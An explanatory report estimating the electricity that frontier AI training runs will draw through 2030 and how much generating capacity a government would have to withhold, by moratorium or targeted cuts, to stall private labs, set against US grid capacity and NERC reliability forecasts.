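# How much generating capacity a state would need to withhold to stall private frontier AI training

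## What would it mean for a state to withhold power from AI labs?

A frontier training run produces one of the most compute-intensive AI models of its time. It usually takes months on one large group of chips, and a few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, carry out most of these runs. The chips are in data centers, the largest of which can draw as much electricity as a big city. That electricity depends on power plants, transmission lines and grid connections, which governments license or regulate. A government that wanted to hold private labs back might therefore try to limit their electricity supply. How much it would have to withhold depends on how much the labs use, how much the country can spare, how the government restricts the supply, and what it would count as success.

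### Why a state might try

Some proposals would move frontier training out of private hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US national project that pooled the private sector's chips would draw about 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or 7.4 billion watts, by the end of 2027. They argue that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national-defense orders ahead of others, to get equipment sooner and requisition the output of nearby power plants.

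Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that, under the same law, the government could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else by monopolizing the computing resources it requires, without nationalizing a company. She notes that it is contested whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

Still, a public project's own needs are a fairly weak reason to withhold electricity from private labs. Berg and Ho looked at two sites already under development, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Expanding either site to 7.4 GW would take only about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania, and they expected chips to run short before power did.

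The other motive is to create a shortage that slows the labs down. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* combines the two motives, proposing that a joint project have at least a short monopoly so that its developer can slow down, or pause for a few months at a time. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a cruder measure in March 2026, a bill to stop the building of AI data centers. The Office of Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), said the aim was to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to advance. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterm elections, Republican Senator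 Josh Hawley also urged his colleagues to back a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

### What the labs use electricity for

Training means running a model over vast amounts of data and gradually adjusting it until it has learned the patterns there. The work is simple arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP, or single operations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 FLOP. To finish in a reasonable time, a lab spreads the work over as many as several hundred thousand chips.

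Power demand depends on the number of chips. Berg and Ho give 10,200 watts for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older design that researchers often use as a standard unit. That is nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, about as much as a small electric heater running continuously. A hundred thousand of these chips need about 130 megawatts (MW), before cooling.

A lab's experiments, the smaller runs it uses to test ideas before and between large ones, take far more computing in total than the final training run. Ostrovsky cites estimates that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Labs also use computing for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do work. A single reply from a free chatbot uses only about 0.6 watt-hours by Ostrovsky's figure, but a popular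 service sends enormous numbers of replies, and models that work as agents use much more energy per task.

The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a lab that loses a tenth of its power can choose which tenth of its work to drop and keep the frontier run going.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so one gigawatt sustained for an hour is one gigawatt-hour of energy. Few sites run at full capacity all year, so a site's annual energy use depends on its average load as well as its capacity. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that an AI training site runs at 80% of its capacity on average, and a very large general-purpose data center at 50%. On those figures, a 125 MW training site and a 200 MW general-purpose site use the same energy in a year, about 876 gigawatt-hours, or as much as 83,000 US households use.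 A state that looked only at annual energy would misjudge how much capacity each site ties up.

Figures for data center power also differ in what they include. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and is what a grid or power plant has to supply. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates peak facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The choice of measure can change a site's rank. In November 2026 the largest site by IT power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW. With the default ratios, however, Colossus 2 would need more facility power, roughly 1,320 MW against 1,240 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates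 to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A training run may also use only part of a site's capacity, since one site can host many jobs at once.

Capacity figures for power plants need a similar correction. Generating capacity, or nameplate capacity, is the most that plants can produce. Accredited capacity is the part that grid planners count on when the system is under the most strain. Solar farms produce nothing on dark winter evenings, and gas plants sometimes fail in the cold. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* lists the accredited percentages for the grid serving much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, where many US data centers are. Dividing by these percentages gives the last column.

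| Type of plant | Share of generating capacity accredited | Capacity needed for 1 GW accredited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 96% | 1.0 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 75% | 1.3 GW |
| Gas, simple turbine | 59% | 1.7 GW |
| Battery, 4 hours | 57% | 1.8 GW |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 2.7 GW |
| Solar, tracking | 7% | 14 GW |

Data centers have helped shape these numbers. Because they run day and night, their growth has pushed PJM's riskiest hours further into the winter, Power Magazine reports. The 7% solar figure means that planners can count on very little solar power in those hours, not that panels produce only 7% of what they could over a year.

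Planners then compare dependable capacity with the highest demand they expect. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, defines reserve margin in *Reserve electric generating capacity helps keep the lights on* (2012) as capacity minus peak demand, divided by peak demand. A grid with 115 GW of accredited capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW therefore has a reserve margin of 15%. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, uses 15% as the target in its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) for grids that run mainly on fuel-burning plants and have set no target of their own.

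The margin is for days that are worse than planners expected. In August 2011, a heat wave pushed demand in Texas about 5% above what they had forecast. The operator avoided a blackout but used nearly all its reserves.

### Two ways to withhold power

A state could create a general shortage by closing power plants, or by refusing to license new ones while demand grows. This would leave less power for everyone on the grid, and markets or grid operators would determine who goes without. Suppose the state in the example shuts 10 GW of its 115 GW. The reserve margin would fall from 15% to 5%, but on an ordinary day nobody, including the labs, would lose power. Expected peak demand would exceed supply only if the state withheld more than 15 GW.

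Even then, the peak would last only hours of a training run that takes months. None of the steps NERC describes for a shortfall singles out AI labs. Operators appeal to the public, call on customers who have agreed by contract to be interrupted, lower the voltage, and finally black out groups of neighborhood lines in turn, typically for 20 to 30 minutes each.

In targeted denial, the state refuses or cuts power to named users, such as AI data centers, while still supplying everyone else. It can do so at two points, and the choice between them greatly affects how many gigawatts it would need to withhold.

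One way to withhold power is to refuse new connections. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate, would have much the same effect by halting construction rather than restricting the electricity supply. It would forbid anyone to start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Data centers already running would keep all their power, so the measure would affect labs only gradually, as the sites they would otherwise have opened fail to appear. The delay could be short, because the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

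A state could also cut existing supply. Texas has a mild version of this, adopted to protect its grid rather than to restrain AI. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, once the grid operator has exhausted nearly all other reserves, it may have large customers with backup generators either switch to them or reduce their load. Large customers are those with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). A separate requirement, for utilities to prepare to curtail such customers in emergencies, applies only to connections made after December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A data center can keep computing on its backup generators, so the Texas law doesn't necessarily stop any work.

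That gap is a general problem for targeted denial, because a lab with its own generation does not depend on a utility's consent. Own generation means power plants that a data center runs for itself, on site or off the public grid. In February 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make data centers bring their own power source, so that households do not pay for it. The bill would leave the government with less electricity that it could cut off, unless it also controlled the private plants or their fuel.

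### Three meanings of "stall"

To stall frontier training could mean preventing a run of a given size, stopping the growth of the power used for training, or keeping the ability of models from advancing. Each calls for a different number of gigawatts. The reason lies in a simple relation:

training compute = IT power × running time × hardware efficiency

Training compute is the total FLOP in a run, and hardware efficiency is the number of operations that chips perform per unit of energy.

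The easiest goal to state is preventing a training run of a given size. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limits on the most powerful AI, uses a cap of 10^27 FLOP as an example. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and Berg and Ho assume that training achieves 40% of that. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would therefore need about 370 MW of IT power for 100 days. A lab could do the same run on 185 MW in 200 days, so limiting power limits the size of a run only if something also limits its duration. Newer chips would need less power. The three largest AI data centers operating in November 2026 each had more than twice the 370 MW, so the state could not enforce this cap just by refusing new connections. It would have to cut power to sites that are already running. Refusing new connections might be enough to enforce a cap a hundred times higher, because no single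 existing site could reach it in 100 days.

A state might instead want to stop the growth of training power and let the labs keep what they have. According to Ostrovsky, the power required for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year. If a lab trains on 1 GW today and would otherwise keep doubling that each year, the state must withhold 1 GW after one year, 3 GW after two and 7 GW after three. The natural way to do this is to refuse new connections. But a lab whose data centers get no more power can still expand training by moving power over from inference, though it would then serve fewer customers.

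Keeping ability from advancing is the most demanding goal. It is also the one many people who call for a pause have in mind. The open letter of March 2023, which the Senate bill quotes, asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time. Ability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, and which can grow even when the power supply does not.

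Suppose, for illustration, that better chips and methods together halve each year the power needed to train a model of a given ability. To keep a lab with 1 GW at its current level of ability, the state would have to cut its power to 0.5 GW after one year and 0.25 GW after two. Refusing new connections would leave the lab with its full 1 GW. Labs find many of their better methods through experiments, so the state would have to withhold power from those too, including ones small enough to run on a few megawatts.

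## How much power will the largest training runs draw by 2030?

Estimating a run's compute from its power takes one more term besides running time and hardware efficiency. Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, and dividing that by its power gives its peak operations per joule (a joule is one watt for one second). Labs get much less than the peak, usually 30–40% of it in large runs, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Engineers call that fraction utilization. The full relation is:

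training compute = power × duration × peak operations per joule × utilization

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a run with 10 GW of facility power. The building block is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with a rated power of 132 kilowatts. Networking and similar equipment add 10%, and cooling and other overhead multiply the result by 1.35, which brings each rack to 196 kilowatts. So 10 GW supports about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. A rack can perform 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format. That comes to 1.84 × 10^12 operations per joule. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilization:

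10^10 watts × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 1.84 × 10^12 operations per joule × 0.3 ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 × 10^28, about a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

Because the four terms multiply, the example is easy to rescale. A 100-day run on 1 GW would use about 5,100 racks and reach about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI has found utilization from 17% to 55% in notable models, and across that range the same run would yield 2.7 to 8.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Using the older 16-bit format would roughly halve the total. A limit on power therefore limits compute only loosely, even before chips improve.

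### How the 2030 forecast works

If utilization stays the same, the power drawn by the largest runs grows each year by the growth factor for compute divided by the growth factors for run duration and operations per joule. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for the nonprofit energy research institute EPRI, applies this rule through 2030.

The first input to EPRI's projection is the training compute of the largest models, which had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that this growth continues, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9 a year.

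The second input is hardware efficiency, measured in operations per joule. It had improved by 26% a year across a broad set of 47 chips, and by 40% a year across nine chips widely used for AI. EPRI averages the two rates to get 33%. It then considers a general move from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which could double efficiency. Spread over five years, that doubling would raise the annual rate to 52%.

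Duration is the third. Among notable models, runs had grown longer by 26% a year, and among the very largest by about 50%. Many now last around 100 days. EPRI expects growth of only 10–20% a year from here, and at 15% a typical frontier run would last 200 days by 2030. Taking the middle of each range gives the yearly growth in power:

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

EPRI repeatedly drew random values from the three ranges. The median result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The fitted trend puts the largest runs at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year produces the published 2030 forecast of 4–16 GW, and the median rate produces about 9.5 GW. The same method gives 1–2 GW for the start of 2028. All of these figures are for peak facility power, including cooling.

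### Why the range is so wide

The top growth rate is about a third higher than the bottom one, but after five years of compounding it leads to four times the power draw. The rates differ largely because of what labs would do once they can't make their runs much longer.

Training runs have a maximum useful length because chips and methods keep improving. A lab that starts a very long run today can lose to a rival that waits, buys better chips and finishes on the same day. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months. More recently, Epoch AI put the limit at about nine months and found that frontier language models would reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, a lab can buy more chips to compensate, which pushes power toward the high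 end. Or it can accept slower growth in compute, in which case power may keep growing at its historical rate of 2.2 times a year, the low end.

The growth rate of compute is uncertain. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, EPRI's formula would give more than 20 GW in 2030. Rising costs could slow this growth. The cost of a frontier run has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and a cluster on EPRI's path would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI says that fourfold annual growth in compute must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s, but that the timing is uncertain.

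More efficient training methods haven't slowed the growth in power draw so far. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed it could match some American models using about a tenth of their training compute and roughly 3 MW of power. The large American cloud companies then raised their AI spending.

The forecast also depends heavily on chips becoming more efficient. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year from Grok 4's level until the start of 2030, the largest run will need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A 200-day run of that size would draw about 33 GW on the GB200 racks in Epoch AI's example. EPRI's median is less than a third of that because EPRI assumes that operations per joule will keep rising every year.

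EPRI's forecast of 4–16 GW doesn't account for whether anyone can build the power plants, transmission lines or chips in time, and EPRI says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030. The range is best read as what labs would want if nothing constrained them. This makes it less useful to a state deciding how much power to withhold. If a shortage of chips or money holds the largest run to 5 GW, a government that leaves 6 GW available for it won't constrain it further.

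### What the sites look like now

The forecast dates from August 2025 and can be checked against the data centers under construction since then. Epoch AI estimates their size from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. By the end of November 2026, it had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to 1,246 MW of IT power, moving it ahead of New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas was third, at 824 MW.

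Assuming Epoch AI's default overhead, Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW of facility power. That is more than twice the 0.7 GW or so that EPRI's high case projects for the largest single run at the start of 2027. So far, sites have grown more than large enough to host the runs in the forecast.

Abilene and New Carlisle use different chips, so they get different amounts of computing from the same power. Abilene has the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100 chips, and New Carlisle has only 818,000 on a quarter more power.

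The largest site in Epoch AI's ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or roughly 2.7 GW with overhead. Three more sites should pass 1.6 GW of IT power that year. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest training run will draw 1.3 to 3.3 GW by mid-2028, so Fairwater Wisconsin could host the median case alone but not the highest one.

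Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, very close to the historic growth in the power of training runs. The record for computing capacity has risen faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first implies that computing per watt at the leading sites has improved by about 43% a year, within the range EPRI assumed.

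Known plans do not match that pace, however. If the record doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present level, it would pass 4 GW of IT power by mid-2028, nearly twice the size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and builders can now finish a very large one in under two years, so a bigger site could still appear. Meta has spoken of expanding its Hyperion site in Louisiana to 5 GW, and the developer Crusoe says its Wyoming site could grow to 10 GW, but neither expansion has a firm completion date. Even EPRI's low case for 2030, 4 GW, is larger than any single site due by 2028, so labs would have to build bigger sites or spread a run over several to reach it.

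Epoch AI reached a similar estimate for 2030 using a different dataset. It found that the power requirements of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and on this trend the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. This growth is slower than EPRI's median, but it starts from a higher level, around 300 MW in 2025.

A site's capacity is a poor guide to how much power one training run draws. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. EPRI notes that Amazon's campus for Anthropic was designed so that a single run could use all of it, but that Amazon may fill it with smaller jobs if runs of that size prove unnecessary. Average consumption at these sites is 60–80% of capacity.

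### What the largest runs draw today

Labs now rarely disclose the compute or power behind their models. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure. xAI trained it and its predecessor, Grok 3, on at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis, in a data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. That was nearly twice the 80 MW on EPRI's trend line for the start of 2025. The higher starting point raises the forecast considerably, since from 150 MW even the historic growth of 2.2 times a year leads to nearly 8 GW at the start of 2030.

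For later models there are only outside estimates. The most detailed is Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov assumes that a leading AI company can devote a quarter to a third of its total computing power to one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. A company with 1–2 GW at the end of 2025 could then use about 300 MW of IT power for a 2026 model. With 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization, that gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the compute used for Grok 4. Nesov thinks this is probably the scale of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment under another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives the same figure for Mythos and for an OpenAI model called Spud, but it uses the same arithmetic and so adds little independent support.

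Nesov's later figures are 1 GW for a 2027 model, 3 GW for 2028, 5 GW for 2029 and about 7 GW for 2030. Each covers hardware in place at the end of the previous year, so the dates roughly match EPRI's start-of-year figures. Nesov's figures leave out cooling, and adding 30% for overhead gives 3.9 GW in 2028, about double the top of EPRI's range. The same adjustment gives 9 GW in 2030, almost exactly EPRI's median.

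The two paths have different shapes because Nesov bases the later years on an industry estimate of how much AI computing capacity the world will have, which roughly accounts for supply limits. On Nesov's path, training compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year from 2025 to 2030, well below EPRI's 4.2. Power grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, the historic rate.

The 3 GW for 2028 looks hard to reach, because no single site in Epoch AI's data will have that much IT power by then and a lab would have to link several. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. That prediction looks too high, with the largest site at a quarter of that power in late 2026.

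OpenAI's total capacity limits how much power its training runs could have drawn. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's disclosures, that the company's fleet roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. About half of its computing in 2025 served users. Final training runs use less than a quarter of the rest, if the estimate Ostrovsky cites for OpenAI still holds. The fleet averaged a little over 1 GW during the year, so this leaves enough for one three-month run at up to about 550 MW, provided that OpenAI made no other final runs. An actual figure of 200 to 400 MW would be consistent with that limit.

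Growth from one model to the next is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5 because the company had turned to post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and had not yet learned to use enormous amounts of compute there. Meanwhile, its overall spending on research computing rose from a projected $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A government that tracked only the largest run would have seen a decline while the lab's need for electricity was growing fast.

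### How much power all AI uses

Total AI data center capacity reached about 30 GW worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world's stock in late 2025 at roughly 15 million. If the five labs' share of power matched their share of computing, they had some 12 GW. Applying OpenAI's ratio of power to computing to all five gives a figure nearer 7 GW, because the newest chips need less power for the same work. Either figure is far more than any single training run drew, and most of the power went to inference and experiments.

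Estimates for the United States alone are rougher. EPRI assumed that the US had half of the world's AI capacity, while the US share was 75% in a dataset of large AI supercomputers. At those shares, the US had between 15 and 22 GW of AI capacity in late 2025.

A year later, the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then in its database had 44% of the world's AI computing. If the current 99 have 45–50%, and their share of power is the same, total facility power is now about 41 to 45 GW worldwide and 20 to 34 GW in the US. The true totals could be somewhat higher, since the tracked sites are mostly new and use less power for the same computing than older ones.

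Epoch AI considers figures above 100 GW worldwide and above 50 GW in the United States plausible for 2030. EPRI reaches these figures in several ways. Extending the recent growth in installed chips gives 60 GW for the US, a rapid expansion of chip production gives 70 GW, and continued 40% growth in the big cloud companies' investment gives 50 GW. Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast that AI investment will grow by only 5% a year gives 30 GW.

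All four projections start from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, a third of what Epoch AI now estimates for the end of that year, so they are probably too low. The US may already have the 30 GW in the most cautious projection. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects slower growth. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030. Tripling Epoch AI's 30 GW would give 90 GW worldwide, although the IEA measures energy used over a year and Epoch AI measures capacity.

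These totals also provide a check on the size of a single run. Epoch AI says that AI power is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If that still holds in 2030, training would draw around 33 GW of a worldwide total of 100 GW. EPRI cites a forecast in which the largest run that year uses about a fifth of all training compute. A run that used a fifth of the year's training energy over 200 days would draw about 12 GW. A 16 GW run would take nearly half of the world's training power while it lasted, which is conceivable for one lab but not for several at once.

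### Low, middle and high estimates by year

The table gives facility power for the largest single run at the start of each year. The low column starts from EPRI's 80 MW and grows 2.2 times a year, the historic rate. The middle column is the geometric mean of EPRI's median and Nesov's estimate after adding 30% to the latter for overhead. EPRI's trend line started below the largest runs of its time, and Nesov's figures rest on a guess about how much of its computing a company would commit to one run, so neither seems reliable alone. The high column uses the larger of Nesov's figure and the top of EPRI's range. The last column shows how much compute the middle estimate would support over 100 days on the GB200 racks in Epoch AI's example, though newer chips would provide more.

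Runs could still draw less power than the low column shows. If larger models stopped earning back their cost, labs might keep their largest runs at a gigawatt or two and use the rest of their power for experiments and inference.

| Start of year | Low | Middle | High | Compute at the middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 0.2 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.4 GW | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 0.4 GW | 0.8 GW | 1.3 GW | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
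| 2028 | 0.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 3.9 GW | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 4 GW | 9 GW | 16 GW | 4.3 × 10^28 FLOP |

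## How large is that demand beside what countries generate, hold in reserve and build?

The United States has roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity connected to its grids, including batteries. The largest training run forecast for 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, and the top of that range is little more than 1% of this capacity. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached about 759 GW in July 2025, a record at the time, and 16 GW is about 2% of that.

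For most of the year demand is much lower. EIA expects US power plants to generate nearly 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, according to a December 2026 report by EconoTimes. That averages about 500 GW, two-thirds of the peak and less than 40% of capacity.

The other 800 GW is not all spare, because solar farms produce nothing at night, some plants are under repair, and others sit behind transmission lines that are already full. A lab that needs several gigawatts can draw only on the dependable capacity left over in the hours when supply is tightest, plus whatever developers add before the run begins.

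### What the United States builds in a year

Developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in the United States in 2025, the most since 2002. They planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar (43.4 GW) and batteries (24 GW) made up 79% of the planned capacity, and most of the rest was wind (11.8 GW) and gas (6.3 GW).

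By midyear they had built only about a quarter of the solar and a third of the batteries planned for the year. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reviews the list of plants that opened in the first six months. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* summarizes the results as 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants.

Half-year figures understate the pace shown by twelve-month counts, because developers finish many projects in December. The US battery fleet grew by 18.2 GW in the year to September 2026, to 55.7 GW, according to EIA data in Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, counted 75 GW of net new capacity of all kinds in the year before this winter, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in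 winter cold* (2026). Energy Central's *Executive Summary — NERC 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* gives a lower NERC count of just over 58 GW for the year before last summer, though the types of plant it lists add up to only 39 GW. The total for 2026 will probably fall between the 53 GW added in 2025 and the 86 GW planned.

Planners can count on far less than these totals. Multiplying each part of the 2026 plan by the accredited percentage that PJM uses gives its dependable value:

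- solar: 43.4 GW × 7% = 3.0 GW
- batteries: 24 GW × 57% = 13.7 GW
- wind: 11.8 GW × 37% = 4.4 GW
- gas, combined cycle: 3.3 GW × 75% = 2.5 GW
- gas, simple turbine: 2.8 GW × 59% = 1.7 GW

The sum is about 25 GW, or 29% of the headline figure. PJM's percentages are low for solar because the riskiest hours on its grid now come in winter. But 40% of the new solar was planned for Texas, where panels help meet demand on summer afternoons. Counting solar at 30%, for instance, would raise the total to 35 GW.

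More than half of the 25 GW comes from batteries, which store energy rather than generate it. A four-hour battery can supply a grid through an evening peak, but it can't power a training run for months unless other plants keep recharging it. Without the batteries, the plan includes about 11.5 GW of dependable capacity, less than one training run would need at the top of the 2030 range.

US solar farms average about a quarter of their full output over a year and wind farms about a third, so the planned ones would supply about 15 GW on average. That could cover most of the energy needed for even a 16 GW run, but the power would not always come at the hours when the run needed it.

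Older plants are also becoming less dependable. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports NERC's finding that the energy plants could not supply because they were unavailable rose in 2025 by 39.8 billion kilowatt-hours for coal and 19.1 billion for gas. Together, these increases are equivalent to losing 6.7 GW of continuous output for the year, more than a training run at the low end of the forecast would use.

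### NERC's warning and the dispute over it

NERC's latest long-term assessment, published in January 2026, found that 13 of the 23 areas it covers in North America face challenges meeting demand over the next ten years. Five of them are at high risk, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favors fossil fuels. NERC calls an area high-risk if the plants planned as of July 2025 would leave shortfalls larger than the area's own reliability target allows. It calls the risk elevated if the area would meet its target but would probably run short in extreme weather.

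Rising demand is the main reason for the warning. NERC forecasts that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in the previous edition, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Winter peak demand is forecast to rise by 245 GW. Owners also expect to retire more than 105 GW of plants, about 10 GW less than they expected a year earlier, Utility Dive reports.

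A rough sum shows why this worries planners. The summer forecast means finding about 22 GW more each year, and retirements take away another 10 GW or so. A year of building at the full 2026 plan adds 25 GW of dependable capacity at PJM's percentages and 35 GW with the more generous figure for solar. So the country either falls short by several gigawatts a year or just about keeps up, depending on how planners count a solar panel. (NERC's figures include Canada, which makes the US position slightly better than this.)

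How capacity is counted matters this much in practice too. In its assessment for the winter of 2025–26, NERC found that peak demand had risen by 20 GW in a year but resources by only 9.4 GW. This was partly because new rules for counting capacity lowered wind's contribution by 14 GW, according to Utility Dive.

The most detailed objection is *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026), which argues that NERC counts too little supply and too much demand. The consulting firm Grid Strategies wrote it for four environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and Earthjustice.

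Their first complaint is that NERC counts too few new plants. Its shortfall analysis includes a plant only once the developer has signed an agreement to connect it to the grid. It leaves out projects that have begun the required studies but not finished them, which have nearly five times as much accredited capacity as the plants it counts. As much as 85% of what enters the queue never connects, but if 15% of the uncounted projects connected, they would still add about three-quarters to NERC's total for new plants. When Brooks and colleagues applied past failure rates region by region, most of the shortfalls disappeared.

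They also object that NERC counts imports only when one region has contracted to buy the power from another. Neighboring regions often help in an emergency without a contract, because storms and heat waves rarely strike everywhere at once. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to the region to its west.

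On demand, they point out that NERC includes a data center once its developer has made enough commitments to start the planning studies, a much easier test than the one for power plants. Developers may also apply for several sites when they intend to build one. About 90 GW of the growth that utilities forecast from 2025 to 2030 comes from data centers, while the investment bank TD Cowen estimated in May 2024 that the supply of chips would allow only 65 GW, though that estimate is old for this industry.

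Brooks and colleagues are probably right that NERC's method is one-sided, and they acknowledge that their own answer depends on permits and grid connections for wind and solar. If either stalls, large parts of the Midwest, Southeast and West run short of power again. They also think the extra transmission lines between regions that NERC recommends are unlikely to exist by 2030.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the supply outlook has improved. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC saw no high-risk regions last summer, though analysts called this a reprieve. MISO's outlook has improved because planned additions now outpace demand growth, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

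This winter also looks better than the last one. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that NERC's assessment of November 18, 2026 again put no region at high risk, even though demand is rising in 21 of the 23 areas. Quebec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk. Walton (2026) writes in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that the grid is in better shape, but that gas pipelines and transmission lines are the weak points in some regions.

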